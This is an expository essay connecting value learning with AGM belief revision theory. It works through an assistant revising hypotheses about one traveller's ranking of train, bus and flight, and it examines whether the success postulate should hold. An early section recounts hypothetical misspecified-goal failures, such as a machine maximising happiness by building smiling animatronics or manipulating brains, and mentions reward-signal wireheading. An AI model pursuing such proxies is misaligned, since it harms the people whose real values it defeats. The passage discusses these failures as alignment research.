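# Belief Revision over Hypotheses about Human Preferences: The Success Postulate in Value Learning

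## Value learning and the logic of belief revision

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system infers what a person values from evidence, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. The system holds hypotheses that each describe one complete way the person's preferences might be, and it revises its beliefs about them when she gives feedback, such as an order, a correction or a comparison between options. Belief revision theory, a branch of logic and philosophy, studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. The dominant theory in this field, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM sets out a short list of postulates for rational belief change, including the success postulate, which requires the agent to believe the new information after revising.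 A value learner that followed AGM would therefore always come to believe its interpretation of the person's latest feedback. The two subjects are connected by the question of whether a value learner has to satisfy this postulate.

### Learning values from evidence

The case for value learning starts from the difficulty of writing goals down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer. The goal as stated does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Soares also discusses Bill Hibbard's early proposal to train a machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then have it maximise happiness. He objects that the machine would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of animatronic figures that mimic happy people. If designers changed the goal to count only real humans, the machine would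 look for the next easiest method, such as manipulating human brains directly.

His alternative borrows from image recognition. Nobody can write a formal criterion by hand for a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to recognise cats from labelled examples, and Soares suggests teaching values in a similar way. However, a data set that rates happy people highly and suffering people poorly fits the hypothesis that people's happiness matters and fits equally well the hypothesis that anything human-shaped and smiling matters. Soares concludes that a safe learner would have to notice such ambiguities and ask its operators about them, which it can hardly do unless it considers more than one hypothesis.

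Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already given this idea a formal shape. A utility function assigns a number to each way things might go, with higher numbers for better ones. Dewey equips the agent with a whole pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that assigns each candidate U a probability P(U | h), given a history h of the agent's actions and observations. The value of an action a is then

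V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

To apply the rule from right to left, the agent takes one complete history h that might follow from the action, looks up the score each candidate gives it, and averages those scores using the candidates' probabilities. It repeats this for every other possible history, averages the results by how likely the action makes each history, and picks the action with the highest average. Each candidate's probability is the one it would have if that history came to pass, as *Value learners & wireheading* notes in restating the rule, so the agent takes account of what it would have learned along the way. Dewey avoided plain reinforcement learning because an agent that maximises a reward signal may drift away from the values the signal was meant to track, according to *Value Learning*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong.

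Later work kept the design. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that starts with a prior distribution over a class of utility functions and updates it on evidence. Such an agent could play chess without knowing at first which board positions are valuable. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the pair can play optimally with policies that depend only on the current state and the assistant's probabilities over reward functions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled such games from fewer than twenty possible goals to more than 10⁴⁰⁰, using a Minecraft building task. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too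 high and inferred the right height after the player broke a single block.

### An assistant that books Ana's travel

In a much smaller case, which is easier to compute by hand, an assistant books travel for a woman named Ana, who can go by train (T), bus (B) or flight (F) and ranks the three without ties. That gives six hypotheses about her preferences, written with the best option first: TBF, TFB, BTF, BFT, FTB and FBT. The assistant believes her order is TBF. Ana then says she would rather fly than take the train.

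Suppose first that the assistant works in Dewey's way and gives a weight of 0.5 to TBF and 0.1 to each of the other five orders. A trip counts 2 if it is Ana's first choice, 1 if it is her second and 0 if it is her last. Before she speaks, the train has an expected value of 1.4, the bus 1.0 and the flight 0.6, so the assistant books trains. Now suppose her remark is nine times as likely if she prefers flying to the train as if she does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each order by the likelihood of the remark under that order, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weight of each of the three orders with the flight above the train rises to about 0.26, and the weight of TBF falls to about 0.15. The expected values become 1.35 for the flight, 1.0 for the bus and 0.65 for the train.

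The assistant now books a flight without having settled whether Ana prefers flying, since about a fifth of its weight is still on orders that rank the train above the plane. It can choose what to book using these weights, without accepting or rejecting the claim that she prefers flying, whereas AGM describes which claims an agent accepts.

### Where AGM came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the subject to two traditions. Computer scientists needed procedures for updating databases, and Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979, programs that kept track of the reasons for each stored belief, were an important step. Philosophers, above all Isaac Levi in the 1970s, were asking what rational belief change requires. AGM came partly from the study of law. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked together on changes in legal codes before they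 joined Gärdenfors, whose early work connected belief change with conditional sentences. Repealing a legal provision has the same structure as giving up a belief, because the remaining provisions may still imply the repealed one, and there may be several ways to choose which others to remove.

Value learning and belief revision then developed largely separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort related work into three groups: inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour), optimal teaching, and the economics of principals and agents. None of these includes belief revision. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) list AI systems that respond to user feedback, corrections and changing preferences as an application of belief change. They also concede that AGM needs an ordering of beliefs by importance but offers little guidance on how to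 obtain one from users or data. Published work that applies the success postulate itself to a value learner is hard to find, and the AGM treatment of Ana's case below applies the general definitions directly.

### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that is closed under logical consequence. This means K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all sentences that follow from a set of sentences A. The agent believes a sentence, disbelieves it by believing its negation, or suspends judgement, whereas a Bayesian agent assigns it a degree of belief (Huber 2013, *Belief Revision I*). Closure requires the agent to believe every consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does, so Levi read K as everything the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion.

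In Ana's case, let T ≻ B mean "Ana ranks the train above the bus". The logic can include rules beyond those for "and", "or" and "not", so we add the rules of a strict ranking: for any two options, one ranks above the other, and if T ≻ B and B ≻ F then T ≻ F. The assistant's belief set then contains T ≻ B, B ≻ F and, by closure, T ≻ F. It also contains infinitely many useless consequences, such as "T ≻ F or Ana owns a horse".

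AGM defines three operations on belief sets. Each takes a belief set and an input, which is the proposition the agent gives the rule when information arrives, and returns a new belief set.

Expansion adds the input p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). It works well when p is consistent with what the agent already believes. If the assistant expands by F ≻ T, it believes both that the flight ranks above the train and that it does not. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so its belief set becomes the whole language.

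Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. Deleting p alone is rarely enough. For example, an assistant that gives up T ≻ F cannot keep both T ≻ B and B ≻ F, because together they imply T ≻ F.

Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent. The Levi identity builds it out of the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first removes the negation of the input, along with enough of the beliefs that support it, and then adds the input to what is left. The first step is the difficult one, because logic alone rarely determines which supporting beliefs to remove. In Huber's example, Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and she also believes that forecasters never make mistakes. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She must give up either her belief in a sunny Wednesday or her belief that forecasters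 never make mistakes. She gives up the first because it is less entrenched, the AGM term for a belief that an agent is more willing to give up.

The assistant faces the same kind of choice when it revises by F ≻ T, taking Ana's words at face value. It contracts by T ≻ F, so it must also give up either T ≻ B or B ≻ F. If T ≻ B is more entrenched, the assistant keeps it, adds F ≻ T and concludes that her order is FTB. If B ≻ F is more entrenched, it concludes that her order is BFT. If neither is more entrenched, it gives up both and leaves the place of the bus open.

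### The eight postulates for revision

AGM places conditions on revision that hold however the agent makes these choices. The first six in the table are the basic postulates, and the last two are supplementary. Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths, so p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅) means that p and q are logically equivalent.

| Postulate | Formula | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The agent believes everything that follows from its revised beliefs. |
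| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the input after the revision. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent gains no belief that does not follow from its old beliefs together with the input. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the input does not contradict its old beliefs, the agent adds the input and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is consistent | An input free of contradiction never leaves the agent with contradictory beliefs. |
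| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Two logically equivalent inputs lead to the same beliefs. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by two claims at once yields no belief that the agent would lack after revising by one and simply adding the other. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ Cn(K ∗ p), then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, revising by both at once loses nothing from that result with q added. |

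Names and wording vary slightly between authors. Huber, for instance, replaces vacuity with "preservation", which requires that K ⊆ K ∗ p if the input does not contradict K. The two are equivalent given the other postulates. Preservation keeps all of K in the revised set, success adds p, and closure adds everything that follows from them, so the revised set contains K + p. By inclusion it contains nothing more. This proof uses success, the postulate that has drawn the most objections.

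An operation satisfies the six basic revision postulates exactly when it is a partial meet revision. To revise by p in this way, the agent first contracts by ¬p. It selects the best of the largest subsets of K that do not imply ¬p and keeps only what the selected subsets have in common. It then adds p. The postulates hold whatever standard of "best" the agent uses. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved the corresponding result for contraction in 1985.

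The supplementary postulates, superexpansion and subexpansion, constrain how revisions by different inputs relate to each other. Suppose that the assistant would respond to F ≻ T by narrowing Ana's order down to FTB or BFT. Now suppose that she had instead said she would rather fly than take either the train or the bus. The extra claim, F ≻ B, is compatible with FTB but not with BFT, so the two postulates together require the assistant to conclude FTB. Without them, it could have concluded FBT, an order it would have ruled out after hearing only F ≻ T, even though nothing Ana added counts against FTB.

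For the shorter remark on its own, the postulates permit seven belief sets. Vacuity does not apply because the assistant already believes T ≻ F, and inclusion imposes no constraint because K + p is the whole language. Success restricts the outcome to the three orders that rank the flight above the train (FTB, BFT and FBT), and consistency requires at least one of them to remain. Any non-empty selection from the three is allowed, from full confidence in a single order to complete openness about where the bus ranks. To choose among these selections, the assistant needs to know how plausible the hypotheses are relative to one another. A system of spheres, a nested arrangement of hypotheses introduced by Adam Grove in 1988, records this information.

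## Representing hypotheses about preferences as a system of spheres

To use Grove's construction, the assistant treats each of Ana's six possible rankings of the train, the bus and the flight as a possible world. In logic, a possible world is a complete description that makes every sentence of the language either true or false. The language here covers only how Ana ranks these three options, so one full ranking is a complete description. Three yes-or-no comparisons would allow eight combinations of answers, but two of them are circular (train over bus, bus over flight, flight over train, and the reverse). A strict ranking can't be circular, which leaves six.

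A proposition is then a set of hypotheses, namely the ones that make it true. If [p] stands for the hypotheses that make the sentence p true, then

[T ≻ F] = {TBF, TFB, BTF}

[F ≻ T] = {BFT, FTB, FBT}

Logical relations become relations between sets. "p and q" corresponds to the overlap of [p] and [q], "not p" corresponds to everything outside [p], and p implies q when [p] lies inside [q]. A belief set K becomes [K], the set of hypotheses that make all of K true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belief sets and sets of worlds match one to one, so the translation loses nothing. The assistant's infinitely many beliefs about Ana's order are represented by the single-member set {TBF}. The more hypotheses [K] contains, the less the assistant believes about what Ana values. If it had no idea of her preferences, [K] would contain all six hypotheses, and if it knew only that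 she prefers the train to the flight, [K] would contain three.

### Building the spheres

When an input is compatible with [K], the assistant simply keeps the hypotheses in [K] that make the input true. Ana's remark that she would rather fly than take the train is incompatible with [K], because {TBF} and [F ≻ T] have no member in common. The assistant therefore has to turn to hypotheses it had ruled out, and it needs to know which of them are most plausible.

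One simple measure is the number of pairs of options that an order ranks differently from TBF. Statisticians call this the Kendall tau distance.

| Hypothesis | Beliefs of the assistant that it makes false | Disagreements with TBF |
|---|---|---|
| TBF | none | 0 |
| BTF | T ≻ B | 1 |
| TFB | B ≻ F | 1 |
| BFT | T ≻ B, T ≻ F | 2 |
| FTB | B ≻ F, T ≻ F | 2 |
| FBT | T ≻ B, B ≻ F, T ≻ F | 3 |

Each sphere collects the hypotheses up to a given number of disagreements:

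S₀ = {TBF}

S₁ = {TBF, BTF, TFB}

S₂ = {TBF, BTF, TFB, BFT, FTB}

S₃ = all six hypotheses

Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, list four conditions that a system of spheres must meet. For any two spheres, one contains the other. The innermost sphere is [K], and the outermost contains every hypothesis. Finally, if any sphere contains a hypothesis that makes p true, there is a smallest sphere that does. Ana's four spheres meet all four conditions, the last because there are finitely many spheres.

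The conditions allow any of the 541 arrangements of the other five hypotheses around TBF, including those with ties. Ordering the hypotheses by their number of disagreements with TBF further assumes that the assistant is more likely to be wrong about a few pairs in Ana's ranking than about many, and that it has no more reason to doubt one pair than another.

### Revising by "the flight over the train"

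Grove's rule for an input p takes the smallest sphere that contains at least one hypothesis making p true. Call it C(p). The revised state is the part of the input that lies inside this sphere:

[K ∗ p] = [p] ∩ C(p)

The assistant checks the spheres from the inside out for the input F ≻ T. S₀ contains only TBF, and S₁ adds BTF and TFB. All three rank the train above the flight. S₂ adds BFT and FTB, which both rank the flight above the train, so C(F ≻ T) = S₂. The revised state is the intersection of S₂ with [F ≻ T], which is {BFT, FTB}. FBT also satisfies the input, but it is excluded because it lies outside S₂.

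The Levi identity gives the same answer. To contract by T ≻ F, the assistant adds to [K] the most plausible hypotheses that make T ≻ F false, which yields {TBF, BFT, FTB}. It then expands by F ≻ T, which removes TBF and leaves {BFT, FTB}.

The assistant now believes a comparison only if both remaining hypotheses make it true. It gives up T ≻ B because BFT ranks the train below the bus, and B ≻ F because FTB ranks the bus below the flight. Each hypothesis makes one of these comparisons true, so the assistant still believes that at least one of them holds. It therefore believes that the bus comes first or last in Ana's order.

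Ana said nothing about the bus, but the assistant still loses both of its beliefs about it. As in the earlier contraction, transitivity forces it to give up at least one. BFT and FTB each make one of the two beliefs false, and these losses count equally, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either order.

A different measure would break the tie. If the assistant had heard Ana praise trains over buses many times and therefore counted a disagreement on T ≻ B as two, FTB would stay at distance 2 and BFT would move out to 3. The same remark would then lead the assistant to FTB alone, which keeps T ≻ B.

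Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, study nearly the same case. They begin with an order that ranks item 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, and revise it by "3 over 1", which the result must contain. Their method ranks the comparisons that the original order states directly and adds them back to the new information level by level, skipping any level that would create a cycle. As in Ana's case, it keeps the higher-ranked of the two original comparisons, and if they tie, it drops both.

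In the tied case, Haret and Wallner's method produces a partial order that places 3 above 1 and leaves 2 unranked. This is compatible with three complete rankings, including 3, 2, 1, which corresponds to FBT, a ranking the spheres exclude. The two methods differ because Haret and Wallner revise a ranking, whereas the assistant revises its beliefs about a ranking. A set of hypotheses can record that the bus is first or last, but a partial order of the three items cannot. Haret and Wallner connect preference revision to aligning artificial agents with people, arguing that an agent cannot learn someone's preferences all at once and must revise along the way.

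Lindström and Rabinowicz proposed that revision should be a relation between belief sets instead of a function, so that one input can have several equally reasonable results. Faced with the tie, an assistant that revised this way could settle on either BFT or FTB, and both would count as proper revisions. Grove's rule returns a single result, in which the assistant suspends judgement between the two.

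### Grove's theorem and entrenchment

Grove published the construction in *Two modellings for theory change* (1988), adapting the nested spheres that David Lewis had used in the 1970s to analyse sentences of the form "if this had happened, that would have happened". His representation theorem establishes that every system of spheres centred on [K] yields a revision function satisfying all eight AGM postulates, and that every revision function satisfying them can be produced by such a system.

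The second half of the theorem matters more for a value learner because it applies even to an assistant designed without spheres in mind. For example, an engineer might write rules by hand for which of Ana's stated preferences to drop. If the assistant's revisions obey the postulates, they match some ordering of the hypotheses by plausibility.

For finitely many worlds, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon later stated the result using an ordering instead of nested sets. As Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) describe it in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, each body of beliefs has its own ranking of all worlds, with ties allowed, and revising by p leaves the best-ranked worlds that make p true.

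A belief set does not determine its own spheres. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, illustrate this with an agent who believes p and q and then learns that at least one of them is false. Agents with this same belief set would keep p or q depending on which they were surer of. Ana's case has the same form, with T ≻ B for p and B ≻ F for q. Two assistants could both believe that her order is TBF, hear the same remark, and end up with different beliefs. The assistant's state therefore has to include its spheres as well as its beliefs. Grove's theorem also supplies one system of spheres for each belief set but does not specify how the system around the old beliefs relates to the one around the new, which becomes a problem when Ana speaks a second time.

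Entrenchment records the same information as an ordering of sentences instead of hypotheses. Gärdenfors laid down five postulates for the relation "p is at most as entrenched as q":

- The relation is transitive.
- If p implies q, then p is at most as entrenched as q, since giving up q would mean giving up p too.
- A conjunction is at least as entrenched as its less entrenched part.
- In a consistent belief set, the sentences the agent does not believe are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
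- Only logical truths are at the top.

Peppas and Williams state when an entrenchment ordering and a system of spheres produce the same revisions. Leaving aside logical truths and contradictions, the condition is that p is at most as entrenched as q exactly when C(¬p) lies within C(¬q). A belief is therefore poorly entrenched if a hypothesis near the centre makes it false. BTF makes T ≻ B false and TFB makes B ≻ F false. Both hypotheses lie in S₁, so the two beliefs are equally entrenched. The smallest sphere containing a hypothesis that makes T ≻ F false is S₂, so T ≻ F is more entrenched than either.

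They also give a rule for revising directly with entrenchment: after revising by p, the agent believes q exactly when "not p, or q" is more entrenched than "not p". To see whether T ≻ B survives the input F ≻ T, the assistant compares "T ≻ F, or T ≻ B" with T ≻ F. BFT, in S₂, makes both false, so the first is no more entrenched than the second, and the assistant gives up T ≻ B. It keeps the claim that at least one of T ≻ B and B ≻ F is true, because only FBT, in S₃, makes "T ≻ F, or T ≻ B, or B ≻ F" false. This matches the result from the spheres.

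These results are somewhat questionable, since T ≻ F follows from T ≻ B and B ≻ F and yet is better entrenched than either. If the assistant had inferred T ≻ F only by combining the other two, it is unclear why it should keep T ≻ F after giving up one of them. Suppose Ana says instead that she prefers the bus to the train. The only order in S₁ that fits is BTF, so the assistant still believes that she prefers the train to the flight.

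An alternative is to store only what Ana told the assistant, in what logicians call a belief base, and derive everything else from that. An assistant whose base contains just T ≻ B and B ≻ F would delete T ≻ B, add B ≻ T, and no longer rank the train against the flight. This seems the better response if T ≻ F was only an inference. The sphere result is better if the assistant had independent evidence for T ≻ F, such as a record of past bookings. Counting disagreements treats all three comparisons as if each had its own evidence.

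### Ranks and firmness

Spheres say which hypotheses are further out but not by how much. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking theory in the 1980s to measure the distance. In Spohn (2009), *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, a ranking function κ gives each hypothesis a number, with higher numbers for stronger disbelief and 0 for at least one hypothesis. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among the hypotheses that make it true, and a contradiction has infinite rank. From this it follows that

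κ(p or q) = min{κ(p), κ(q)}

The disagreement counts in Ana's case already have this form, so TBF has rank 0, BTF and TFB have rank 1, BFT and FTB have rank 2, and FBT has rank 3. The assistant disbelieves a proposition if its rank is above 0, and believes p if it disbelieves "not p". The firmness of a belief is the rank of its negation, which is the lowest rank of any hypothesis that makes the belief false. Spohn calls this firmness the positive rank.

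The firmness of T ≻ F is the lowest rank among the hypotheses that make it false. These are BFT and FTB at rank 2 and FBT at rank 3, so the firmness is 2. T ≻ B and B ≻ F each have firmness 1, and the claim that at least one of them is true has firmness 3. A conjunction is as firm as its least firm part, so the assistant's belief that Ana's order is TBF, which combines T ≻ B and B ≻ F, has firmness 1.

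These numbers also allow a stricter standard of belief. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, point out that belief can require firmness above some threshold z instead of above 0, and that the agent's beliefs stay consistent and closed under logical consequence whatever z is. With z = 1, the assistant would no longer believe it knows Ana's full order, only that she prefers the train to the flight.

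With probabilities, two claims can each be likely enough to believe when their conjunction is not. Under the weights from the earlier example, 0.5 on TBF and 0.1 on each other order, T ≻ B and B ≻ F each have probability 0.7, but the two together have probability 0.5. An assistant that believed every claim with probability above 0.6 would believe that Ana ranks the train over the bus and that she ranks the bus over the flight, but not that her order is train, bus, flight.

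Grove's rule uses only the order of the ranks. Raising every rank from 2 upwards by ten would not change the assistant's first revision in response to any remark. The sizes of the gaps between ranks matter when feedback can shift a belief by a certain amount, and Kern-Isberner and colleagues report a way to measure them. If an agent's successive contractions behave as ranking theory requires, those contractions determine its ranks up to a multiplicative constant.

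### Spheres and probabilities compared

Most of the value learners described earlier hold a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome. The laws of ranking theory resemble those of probability, with the minimum in place of the sum and addition in place of multiplication, so a rank behaves roughly like the order of magnitude of a probability. Kern-Isberner and colleagues nevertheless decline to define ranks through probabilities because of the threshold problem just described.

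To compare the spheres with a probability distribution, suppose the assistant also gives each order a weight of 10 to the power of minus its rank, rescaled so the weights sum to one. TBF then has a probability of about 82 per cent. Conditioning on F ≻ T leaves BFT and FTB with about 48 per cent each and FBT with about 5 per cent. The spheres and the distribution give the same leading hypotheses, but under the distribution FBT still has some weight in the assistant's decisions.

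When there are many hypotheses, the assistant can fully believe one that is probably false, because the probabilities of its rivals add up and their ranks do not. If Ana had ten ways to travel, there would be more than 3.6 million orders. Under the same tenfold rule, the leading order would have a probability of only 39 per cent, but the assistant would still fully believe it because every rival has rank 1 or more. A learner that must distinguish between many possible goals, like the Minecraft assistant with its 10⁴⁰⁰, would often make this mistake if it relied on ranks.

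**Strength of preference.** A strict order records that Ana prefers the train to the bus, but not by how much. Suppose the assistant can buy her a bus ticket or put her on a waiting list that gives her an even chance of the train or the flight. If the train scores 2 and the flight 0, she should take the bus if it scores 1.8 and join the list if it scores 0.2. Both cases fit TBF, so an assistant that is certain of her order still cannot choose. An assistant with a distribution over reward functions can, because each function gives the bus a score.

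The limitation comes from using orders as hypotheses. The assistant could arrange reward functions in spheres instead, but there are infinitely many of them, and Falakh and colleagues describe two difficulties that can then arise. The language may have no sentence that picks out the resulting set of hypotheses, and there may be no best-ranked hypothesis to select. Suppose the assistant believes that the bus scores at most 1 and finds higher scores steadily less plausible. It then learns that the bus scores more than 1. A score of 1.01 is more plausible than 1.1, 1.001 is more plausible still, and so on without end, so there is no smallest sphere containing a hypothesis that fits. The fourth condition on spheres rules out this arrangement. Spohn avoids the problem by allowing only whole-number ranks, because any set of whole numbers has a lowest member. In practice the assistant would have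 to sort scores into bands. With a probability distribution, it could condition on scores above 1 without using bands.

The spheres for Ana have to come from outside the postulates, a gap that Almeida and Casals concede. Haret and Wallner observe that one can infer the ranking of comparisons behind an agent's revisions from the revisions themselves, but this helps an observer more than it helps the assistant. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a study of how consistent language models are in their values, proposes that disagreement in training text could indicate entrenchment, so that claims the text repeats consistently would be well entrenched and contested ones would not. It adds that nobody yet has operators that measure contradiction or consequence inside neural networks, so the proposal remains untried.

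Assigning probabilities involves the same difficulty. Spohn says that he picks the ranks in his examples arbitrarily but plausibly, just as he would have to pick subjective probabilities. An order also requires less detail than a distribution, since the assistant can rank BFT and FTB equally without deciding how much less likely they are than TBF.

The advantage of a distribution is in how it is updated. A Bayesian learner has to specify how likely each remark is under each hypothesis, and these likelihoods determine how the remark changes the weights. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) models a story about reports on two hidden coins with both a Bayesian model and a plausibility order. The Bayesian model could include the independence of the reports in its likelihoods, whereas a plausibility order over the positions of the coins could not represent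 it. For Ana's assistant, the corresponding information would be how reliable her remarks are and whether a comment about flights is also evidence about buses.

**Preferences missing from the list.** Ranking theory assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses is true. But all six orders are wrong if Ana is indifferent between the train and the flight, or if she prefers the train for short journeys and the flight for long ones. If she says that she is indifferent, the ranking rules treat her statement as a contradiction because no hypothesis makes it true. Accepting it, as the success postulate requires, leaves the assistant with a contradictory belief set.

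A distribution over the same six orders gives indifference a weight of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The distribution fails less abruptly, though, since mixed remarks about different journeys would shift weight towards the order that fits them best. The remedy in both cases is a longer list of hypotheses. Allowing ties would raise the number from 6 to 13, and letting preferences depend on the length of the journey would raise it much further. No list covers everything, and the harm done by a missing hypothesis depends on how the assistant acts.

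**Acting when several hypotheses remain.** After Ana's remark the assistant believes that her order is BFT or FTB. It can rule out the train, because the flight is better under both. The bus is best under BFT and the flight is best under FTB, and nothing in the belief set settles which to choose. AGM has no rule for this choice, but the assistant could add one, such as choosing the option whose worst case is best. It would then choose the flight, which is never last, over the bus, which is last under FTB.

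With probabilities, the assistant can apply Dewey's averaging directly. If BFT and FTB each have probability one half, and the options score 2, 1 and 0 as before, the flight has an expected value of 1.5, the bus 1.0 and the train 0.5. The assistant could also ask Ana whether she prefers the bus or the flight, since either answer would eliminate one of the two orders. Spheres are enough to identify this question, but a distribution also lets the assistant calculate how much the answer would help. The answer would raise the expected score of the booking from 1.5 to 2, so asking is worthwhile if it inconveniences Ana by less than half a point.

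## The success postulate and what it forces

In terms of hypotheses, the success postulate, p ∈ K ∗ p, becomes

[K ∗ p] ⊆ [p]

The revised state has to lie inside the input. Grove's rule always satisfies this condition because it selects the part of the input within a certain sphere. The condition doesn't depend on spheres or ranks, so it applies however implausible the input was. If Ana had praised trains for years and every order with the flight above the train had rank 50, a single remark in favour of flying would still move the assistant to one or more of those orders.

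Success adds something to the other postulates only when the input contradicts what the agent believes. When the input is consistent with those beliefs, vacuity already gives K ∗ p = K + p, which contains p. *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) calls these two cases severe and mild revision, respectively. If an assistant has no view on whether Ana prefers the train to the flight and she says she does, vacuity alone is enough for it to believe her. It needs success when she corrects a belief it already holds.

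Friedman and Halpern report that Hans Rott described the success postulate in 1989 as "beyond controversy", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls it the most controversial of the six basic AGM postulates. Some critics of AGM still keep it. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, presents a weaker system in which an agent may give up old beliefs even when the input is compatible with all of them, but must still believe the input.

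### The last word wins

Take any claim p that could be true or false. Revise K by p, and then revise the result by ¬p. Applying success to the second revision gives

¬p ∈ (K ∗ p) ∗ ¬p

By the consistency postulate, the agent no longer believes p. The proof does not depend on K, how reliable either input was, or how many times the agent had heard p before. If Ana says she would rather fly than take the train and later says the reverse, the assistant ends up believing she prefers the train. If she makes the same remarks in the opposite order, it ends up believing she prefers to fly. It also ends up believing this if she says ten times that she prefers the train and then once that she prefers to fly.

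Friedman and Halpern avoid this by assuming that the agent knows its observations to be true. Since AGM also assumes that the world does not change, an agent that has observed p can never later observe ¬p, because one of the two would be false. They compare this treatment of observations with Bayesian conditioning, which gives an observed event probability 1. But Ana can send both messages, and an assistant that treated each remark as known truth could not process the later one.

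### What success leaves open

Success requires the assistant to believe the input immediately after revising, but it does not determine how firmly. Friedman and Halpern discuss a rule by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl that gives a newly believed input a firmness of 1, the lowest a belief can have. In Friedman and Halpern's own model, an observation has infinite firmness. Both approaches satisfy success, and Friedman and Halpern say that if observations are believed but not known to be true, no particular degree of firmness seems well motivated.

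Success also does not determine whether the belief survives the next input. Suppose Ana says that she would rather fly than take the train, and then adds that the bus is her second choice. The two remarks are compatible, since FBT makes both true. But after the first remark, the assistant believes that the bus comes first or last, so the second remark contradicts its beliefs. How it responds depends on how it rearranged its ranks after the first remark.

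Lin describes two ways of doing this. Conservative revision moves only the most plausible hypotheses that fit the input to the front and keeps the rest in their old order. Radical revision puts every hypothesis that fits the input ahead of every one that doesn't. The table compares them with Darwiche and Pearl's rule, starting from the ranks given earlier.

| Rule | Ranks after "I would rather fly than take the train" | Firmness of F ≻ T | Possible orders after "the bus is my second choice" |
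|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative revision | BFT and FTB 0, TBF 1, BTF and TFB 2, FBT 3 | 1 | TBF |
| Darwiche and Pearl's rule | BFT and FTB 0, TBF and FBT 1, BTF and TFB 2 | 1 | TBF, FBT |
| Radical revision | BFT and FTB 0, FBT 1, TBF 2, BTF and TFB 3 | 2 | FBT |

All three rules satisfy success for both remarks. Under conservative revision, the assistant goes back to believing that Ana prefers the train to the flight, although she never withdrew her remark about flying. Under Darwiche and Pearl's rule, it suspends judgement between the two, and under radical revision it still believes that she prefers the flight.

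Success doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. If Ana's real order is TBF and she types "flight" where she meant "train", the revised state must lie inside F ≻ T, so it excludes her real order. A true input can also lead to a false belief. If her real order is FBT, her remark that she would rather fly than take the train is correct, but the assistant concludes that her order is BFT or FTB, wrongly placing the bus first or last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belief revision theory is concerned mainly with consistency, while formal learning theory studies how inquiry can reach the truth.

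Believing what Ana says is also different from doing what she wants. The assistant that used probabilities booked a flight after her remark without coming to believe her claim. Conversely, an assistant that believes F ≻ T might book a bus, because BFT is still possible.

### From feedback to acceptance

These distinctions matter for the argument that a value learner has to accept the latest feedback. Applied to Ana, it has four premises:

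1. Ana's feedback expresses a claim about her preferences.
2. The assistant uses that claim as the input to its revision rule.
3. The revision rule satisfies success.
4. The assistant acts on what it believes.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the assistant believes Ana's latest feedback, whatever it believed before. Premise 4 extends this to the assistant's behaviour. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny at least one premise.

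Premise 1 is needed because a revision rule operates on sentences that can be true or false. An order such as "Book the flight" is neither, so the assistant has to find a claim that corresponds to it, such as "I would rather fly than take the train." One can deny the premise by treating Ana's order as only an instruction, not a claim about her preferences.

Even if Ana's feedback expresses a claim, the assistant could revise by a different one, such as "Ana said that she would rather fly". Success would then require it to believe that she said so, but it could still doubt that she meant it. The argument needs premise 2 to rule this out.

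Premise 3 is a choice about how to design the assistant. Lin distinguishes a formal constraint, which an agent may satisfy or violate, from the normative claim that a rational agent satisfies it. He notes that most belief revision theories are understood to make such claims only about idealised, perfectly rational agents, and argues that their defenders must still explain what follows for ordinary agents. So even someone convinced that a perfect reasoner would satisfy the success postulate needs a further reason to build it into Ana's assistant. Other rules can reject some inputs, or change the assistant's confidence without requiring it to accept or reject anything.

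Premise 4 connects belief with behaviour, which AGM does not cover. One can deny it for an assistant that follows orders whatever it believes, or for one that chooses the option with the highest expected value.

### A circular message

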